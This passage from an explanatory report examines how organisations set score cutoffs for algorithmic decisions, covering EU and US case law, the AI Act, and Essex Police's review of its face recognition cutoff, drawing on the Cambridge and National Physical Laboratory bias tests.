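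Using the median lets a vendor test its tool without knowing each customer's cutoff. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, whose cutoffs may differ. But a job with 200 applicants and ten interviews has a cutoff near the top 5%, where a comparison at the median is least informative. The city could fix this by also requiring the ratio at the employer's own cutoff, or at several cutoffs if the employer has not chosen one.

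### Who answers for the cutoff

In Europe, a company that only supplies scores can be responsible for the decisions others make with them. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, estimated a woman's chance of repaying, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave only general information, arguing that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

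The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits fully automated decisions with serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The Court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. Landlords using SafeRent did not know how its scores worked either.

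Whether the ruling applies depends on how the recipient uses its cutoff. If a lender rejects nearly everyone below a fixed score, the agency's score counts as a decision, but it may not if the lender weighs it with other evidence. Austria's employment service won its case in 2025 because advisers kept full authority to depart from the score. The test therefore encourages real human judgment, but it also gives deployers a reason to describe routine approval as judgment. Counting how often staff depart from the cutoff would help distinguish the two.

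In a second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that a company might provide one by showing how different personal details would have changed the result. People could then learn something about where the cutoff lies.

American courts have differed on whether a vendor can be liable for decisions made with its product. The SafeRent judge let a claim against the scoring company proceed, but the Second Circuit held that CoreLogic's customer had made the decision. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker claims that Workday's hiring software rejected him because of his race, age and disability. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used the software. The age claim may prove important because the Office of Legal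 Counsel's opinion expressly does not cover disparate-impact cases about age.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it. Its strictest rules cover high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and many police systems. Providers of these systems must test them, control the risk of bias and state their accuracy in the instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

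A deployer that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, including assessing again whether the system complies. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Moving a cutoff within a range the provider tested and described would not meet the definition. Moving it outside that range might, if the change made the system less accurate or more biased than the Act allows, but no court has settled the point.

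A new cutoff that is not a substantial modification could still breach the duty to follow the instructions. Under these rules, a police force that searched faces at 80% when the supplier's instructions required 99% would risk breaching that duty, a risk that Amazon's blog post did not create. But a provider can avoid this by permitting a very wide range of cutoffs, and the Act does not specify which fairness measure the system must meet at each end of that range.

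Section 149 of the Equality Act also requires British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after its live face recognition cameras scanned him, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. The force had never tried to verify that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force, which could not delegate its duty. The court also held that it was not enough for an officer to check each match before anyone acted on it.

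The court required the police to investigate whether the software was biased. It did not find that the software was biased or require a particular error rate. A force that studied the evidence and still chose a low cutoff could therefore comply, though it would have trouble defending a change made only because officers wanted more leads, as in the 2024 reversal. The court also held that the legal framework gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where to use the cameras, but it set no rules for the cutoff.

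The government's planned framework for police biometrics could let a regulator set cutoffs. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office proposed legislation that would give law enforcement and other public bodies specific powers and obligations when they use the technology. A new oversight body would take over the functions of existing regulators, with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If those standards include cutoffs, police forces could no longer lower them on their own authority.

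## Deciding, recording and revisiting a cutoff

The law mostly leaves deployers to choose their own cutoffs. A deployer that wants to choose one with fairness in view could work through these steps:

1. State what each kind of error does, and to whom.
2. Measure each group's error rates at every cutoff that anyone might plausibly choose, and report how uncertain they are.
3. Reject any cutoff that breaks a limit stated in advance, such as a maximum false positive rate for every group.
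4. Have named people choose among the rest, including people whom the errors would affect.
5. Record the choice, the reasons and the rejected options.
6. Require the same approval for any later change.
7. Test again on a schedule, and whenever the software or the population changes.

Police chiefs took a month to reverse the cutoff of the national face search tool in 2024, and they skipped most of these steps. Essex Police, a force east of London, by contrast stopped using its live face recognition cameras for about eight months while it reviewed their cutoff. It had two outside tests to draw on, consulted an ethics committee and published its reasons. Outsiders can therefore check each step of the decision, which has several gaps.

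### What the errors do in Essex

Since August 2024, cameras on the force's vans have compared passers-by with a watchlist of about 2,000 people. The software, made by the Israeli company Corsight, gives each comparison a score of up to 100, and the force has always used a cutoff of 55. After an alert, an officer compares the two images before anyone approaches the person.

A false alert can lead police to stop the wrong person, while a missed match can leave a wanted person at large or a missing child unfound. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the software, notes in its report for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser that a false alert may also harm a person on the list by recording them as present when they are somewhere else.

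The laboratory considers false alerts generally worse for the person concerned than missed matches. It uses the limit suggested in national police guidance, fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people who pass the cameras, and checks whether the rate for the worst-affected group is within it.

### Two tests of the same cutoff

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's live facial recognition vans in Chelmsford. At a cutoff of 55, the system identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist who walked past, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than others. If 100 Black people and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, the system would identify about ten more Black people than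 white people, according to the force's own *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026).

False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, compared with one in four participants. The Cambridge report described this as "unlikely to be due to chance alone", according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. If false matches fell on participants at random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

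The laboratory ran the same software on footage of its 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. The software found 89% of them at a cutoff of 55. At 55, 60 and higher settings such as 65, no difference between ethnic groups or sexes was statistically significant. The next table uses the laboratory's results for a very large watchlist of 180,000 images.

| Cutoff | Recall, Black men | Recall, white men | Gap in points | False positive rate, Black women | False positive rate, white women |
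|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5 | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 7 | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 8 | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 9 | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 87% | 80% | 7 | 0% | 0% |

The software recognised the same groups best in both tests, and the table helps explain why the tests led to different advice. The Cambridge researchers were concerned about unequal recall and suggested a cutoff below 55. Lowering the cutoff from 60 to 45 narrows the recall gap but raises the false positive rate for Black women from 0.33% to 5.02%. At a cutoff of 50, the laboratory counted 21 false alerts, and its rates imply that 19 of them concerned Black volunteers, who made up 28% of all volunteers.

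As in the NeoFace test, false alerts at the higher settings were too rare to reveal a gap, and only three volunteers had any at 55. One Black woman seems to have accounted for five of the seven alerts, which means the system flagged her on half of her walks. False alerts may therefore fall repeatedly on the few people who resemble someone on the list.

Part of the recall gap may come from where the volunteers walked. Recall was 93% at Piccadilly Circus and 84% on one of the Oxford Street days, and more of the Black volunteers attended the Piccadilly Circus session. This nine-point difference is slightly larger than the range across demographic groups.

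Different test conditions may explain why the laboratory found 89% of listed people and the Cambridge team found only half. The laboratory used footage recorded on bright summer days, and its volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached. The Cambridge team tested the force's own vans on an Essex street. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force also replayed the footage at a cutoff of 40. The live system had correctly found four people on the list, and the replay raised alerts for four more who appeared to be on it. The sample is tiny and nobody confirmed the extra identities, but the replay fits the Cambridge figure better. The Cambridge result seems the better guide to how many people the force misses.

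### Choosing between 51 and 55

The force had given more than one cutoff before the tests. In an early equality assessment, it promised a setting of "0.6 or above", as Computer Weekly reported, although it was using 55. The 0.6 came from a test of NEC's software, whose scores are on a different scale. In a trial in July 2024, officers walked past the cameras and the force judged a setting of 45 safe because it produced no false alerts. It then chose 55 out of caution, but Jennings does not explain why it chose 55 rather than 50 or 60.

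The force asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret both sets of results. He advised against going below 50 without an exceptional need, and against going above 55 because police would miss too many offenders. A cutoff of 51 was possible, but he thought a 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" 0.23% more false alarms, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*. The force kept the cutoff at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026.

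The 1.7% in this advice is a share of the people on the watchlist who walk past, while the 0.23% is a share of everyone else who walks past. The 0.23% also appears to come from the laboratory's 180,000-image list, and false alerts fall roughly in proportion as the list gets shorter.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures for the first 22 deployments after the restart. The cameras scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, all of them correct. If the software was finding 89% of listed people, it would have found about three more with a cutoff of 51. That cutoff would also have added about 810 false alerts with a list of 180,000 images, but only about nine with a list of 2,000. With the smaller list, that is about three false alerts for each extra person found, rather than 250.

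A reasonable person might accept that trade or refuse it. In the laboratory's results, lowering the cutoff from 55 to 50 produced 14 more false alerts, 13 of them for Black volunteers, which is a good reason to refuse. The one-in-1,000 limit rules out a cutoff of 40, but the force must still choose among the rest. With a list of 1,800 images, the laboratory considered even 45 equitable, because the false positive rate for Black women would be about one in 2,000.

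Police officers made that choice, with a scientist's advice. At its November meeting, the Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent body that advises public services in Essex, asked how the force made sure that its interventions did not differ between groups. In minutes dated 2 December, the Data Ethics Committee (2025) told the force not to ignore either test, to bring the two research teams together to explain why they differed, and to plan regular testing. It did not recommend a cutoff. The force's account of its consultations does not mention a joint meeting of the researchers.

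### Critics and gaps in the record

The force had run a trial in July 2024, so the campaign group Big Brother Watch overstated its case when it accused the force of trusting the supplier's claims and deploying a system it "had not even tested". But the trial produced no false alerts, so it could not be used to compare groups, and the independent tests came after the cameras were in use. Akiko Hart, director of the civil liberties organisation Liberty (2026), warned that the public would continue to be wrongly identified. False alerts are a concern at lower cutoffs, but the clearest disparity at 55 was in correct identifications. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, told Wilding and Booth that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if Black, and that this "warrants further investigation".

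The force has given inconsistent accounts of several matters. In its public statement, it attributes the pause to the Cambridge findings, while Jennings dates the pause to 26 August 2025, after three false alerts in nine days. Biometric Update attributed it to an audit by the data protection regulator, but the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the pause began before the audit.

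On a public web page, Essex Police blames poor images for all four false alerts up to that point. Jennings records that one of the August images was of reasonable quality and that another was well above the recommended size. The match with the second image, a side view of a missing child, scored 75.46. No cutoff under discussion would have prevented that alert, and the laboratory had seen no false alerts above 61.

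The same page gives 108,000 faces scanned in 76 deployments, while Jennings's assessment gives almost 2.6 million. The smaller figure cannot be right, since the Southend deployment alone scanned 39,401. But at the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800 images, scanning 2.6 million faces should have produced about 45 false alerts, and the force recorded four. Essex may have had fewer passers-by from the groups with the most false alerts, or the force may not have counted alerts that an officer dismissed on screen.

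Essex Police (2026) make a more serious error in their policy. They cite the Cambridge tests as evidence that a setting of 55 gives equitable performance, although the Cambridge researchers found a significant disparity at that setting and suggested a lower one. An officer who read only the policy would not know that the evidence conflicted.

The force now reviews alerts, interventions and arrests every quarter by age, sex and ethnicity. These reviews could show whether officers treat people differently after an alert, but not whether the software misses more white people than Black people on the list. To compare recall across ethnic groups, the force would need to know which people on the list walked past undetected and what their ethnicity was, but it does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its lists. So its finding of no disparity in outcomes does not contradict the Cambridge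 result.

Jennings wrote and owns the equality assessment, and he also authorises deployments. Naming him makes him accountable, but a second person should own the assessment. The policy requires each deployment record to state the cutoff, which makes an unannounced change easier to discover. A rule sending any change back to everyone who approved the original cutoff would be a stronger safeguard, particularly in urgent cases, when an inspector can authorise a deployment.

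### How examiners set pass marks

Testing bodies have documented their choice of cutoffs for decades. The best-known method for choosing one is named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of subject experts first agrees on what a barely competent candidate can do. Each panellist then estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. A panellist's estimates add up to the candidate's expected score, and the average of these scores across the panel becomes the recommended pass mark.

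On a five-question test, a panellist who estimates chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 expects a score of 3.2. If a colleague's estimates add up to 2.8, they would recommend the average, 3, as the pass mark. In most modern versions, the panellists discuss their differences, see how hard the questions proved in practice and how many candidates would fail, and then estimate again. A separate board usually makes the final decision.

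The method's weakness is that people are poor at imagining a borderline candidate. Impara and Plake found in 1998 that even teachers who knew their pupils misjudged how the borderline ones would do. Different methods can also produce different pass marks for the same test, so documenting the procedure does not make the pass mark objectively correct.

Angoff's method does not transfer directly to a face match or a risk score. Panellists can read an exam question and judge how hard it is, but they cannot tell from a similarity score of 55 what a borderline case looks like. An exam panel also asks how much a candidate should know, whereas a police force has to weigh harm to passers-by against harm to victims of crime. And the panellists are usually experts in the subject, not people whom a wrong decision would hurt.

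Its procedures are more useful. Panellists commit to a judgment privately before they hear from anyone senior, and the spread of their answers shows how much the result depends on who is on the panel. A panel in Essex could ask each member how many false alerts they would accept to find one more wanted person, and how the answer would change if nearly all those alerts flagged Black people. Members would then see the error rates at each cutoff, discuss them and answer again.

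### Asking people to weigh the errors

Boone and colleagues used a similar approach in medicine in 2013, when they offered 75 patients and 50 health professionals a choice between two bowel scans, one of which found more cancers but raised more false alarms. They varied the number of false alarms to find the point at which each person stopped preferring the more sensitive scan. The typical participant accepted about 2,250 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found, but only about six for each additional polyp. For cancer, patients tolerated more than three times as many false alarms as the professionals did. A panel of professionals alone would therefore have set a stricter cutoff than the patients wanted.

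People agree less about fairness between groups. Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to compare pairs of models for deciding bail. Each model made one property equal across racial groups and left another unequal. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but on each trade-off a substantial minority strongly favoured the other side. A survey average would hide that disagreement, so a deployer should also report the spread of answers.

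People's answers also depend on how the information is presented. In 2020 Shen and colleagues tested different ways of showing 483 people the errors of a tool that predicts reoffending. People understood the errors better when they were described in terms of the actual decision instead of with labels such as "false positive", and flow charts helped more than the standard table. In 2021 van Berkel and colleagues asked 80 people whether it was fair for a model to use particular facts about a person. Their answers changed depending on whether the same information was shown as text or as a scatterplot. Anyone consulting the public about a cutoff should therefore try at least two presentations, including counts of people, and check whether the preferred cutoff changes. People could easily answer differently when shown the percentages in the Essex advice than when shown the counts of three and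 nine.

British consultations about police cameras have mostly asked broader questions than where to set the cutoff. In the ICO's research, 53% of people named accuracy as a top priority for regulating face recognition, and 33% named safeguards against bias. Jennings summarises a University of Essex survey of 115 members of the public, which found that trust was the strongest influence on support for the cameras and privacy was the main obstacle. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) comes closer to a panel. Its briefing on live face recognition mentions past errors affecting Black women and the Metropolitan Police's claim that some settings show no significant differences. But people would need the error rates at several settings to say which setting they preferred.

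### Why cutoffs go stale

The effects of a fixed cutoff can change when the population shifts. Wong and colleagues reported in 2021 that alerts from a widely used model for detecting sepsis rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital turned its alerts off in April 2020.

People also adapt to a cutoff. Colombia used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes. Camacho and Conover showed in 2011 that after local officials learned the formula, an unusually large number of households scored just below the qualifying line. Essex Police announces deployments several days in advance, so some wanted people may stay away, and the people who pass the cameras may differ from those in any test.

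New software can change the meaning of every score. Suppose an update to the model in the running example lowers everyone's score by 0.2 but keeps their ranking the same. A cutoff of 0.5 then flags only the people who used to score 0.7 or more, and recall falls in both groups, as it did when the care programme lost 450 of its places. Exam boards handle this problem by putting some of the same questions in the old and new versions of a test to find the new mark that matches the old standard. A police force could do the same by running one set of photographs through both versions of its software.

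Essex needs such a check. After the Cambridge results, Corsight changed its algorithm to reduce the recall gap and told the force that more improvements would follow. The force also raised the minimum size of the live faces the system considers from 50 pixels to 60, which could lower recall even if the cutoff stays at 55. It has published no new error rates by group for the altered system, only a reported run of deployments without a false match. Its policy links repeat testing to changes in equipment or software, so these changes should trigger a new test.

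Drift between groups has been measured in PATTERN, the American prison tool, which increasingly overpredicted reoffending by Black men. A cutoff that seemed tolerable for people released in 2016 and 2017 was noticeably harsher on Black men released in 2019, even though the formula was the same.

In March 2026 the ICO called on all forces to test routinely for bias. These tests have to be large enough to detect it. If a group's members pass the cameras 3,000 times without a false alert, the force can be about 95% confident that the group's false-alert rate is below one in 1,000, provided the passes involve many different people. The 60 Black women in the laboratory test made only about 600 passes. If the system finds about half of the people on its list, a test needs roughly 400 people from each group to detect a ten-point gap in recall.

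Essex already has a way to collect some of this data. At the start of some deployments, volunteers from the force walk past the cameras with their own photographs on a test watchlist, which shows how many of them the system misses. If the force used five new volunteers from each group at every deployment and recorded each person's ethnicity, it would reach 400 per group in 80 deployments, slightly more than the 76 it ran in its first year.
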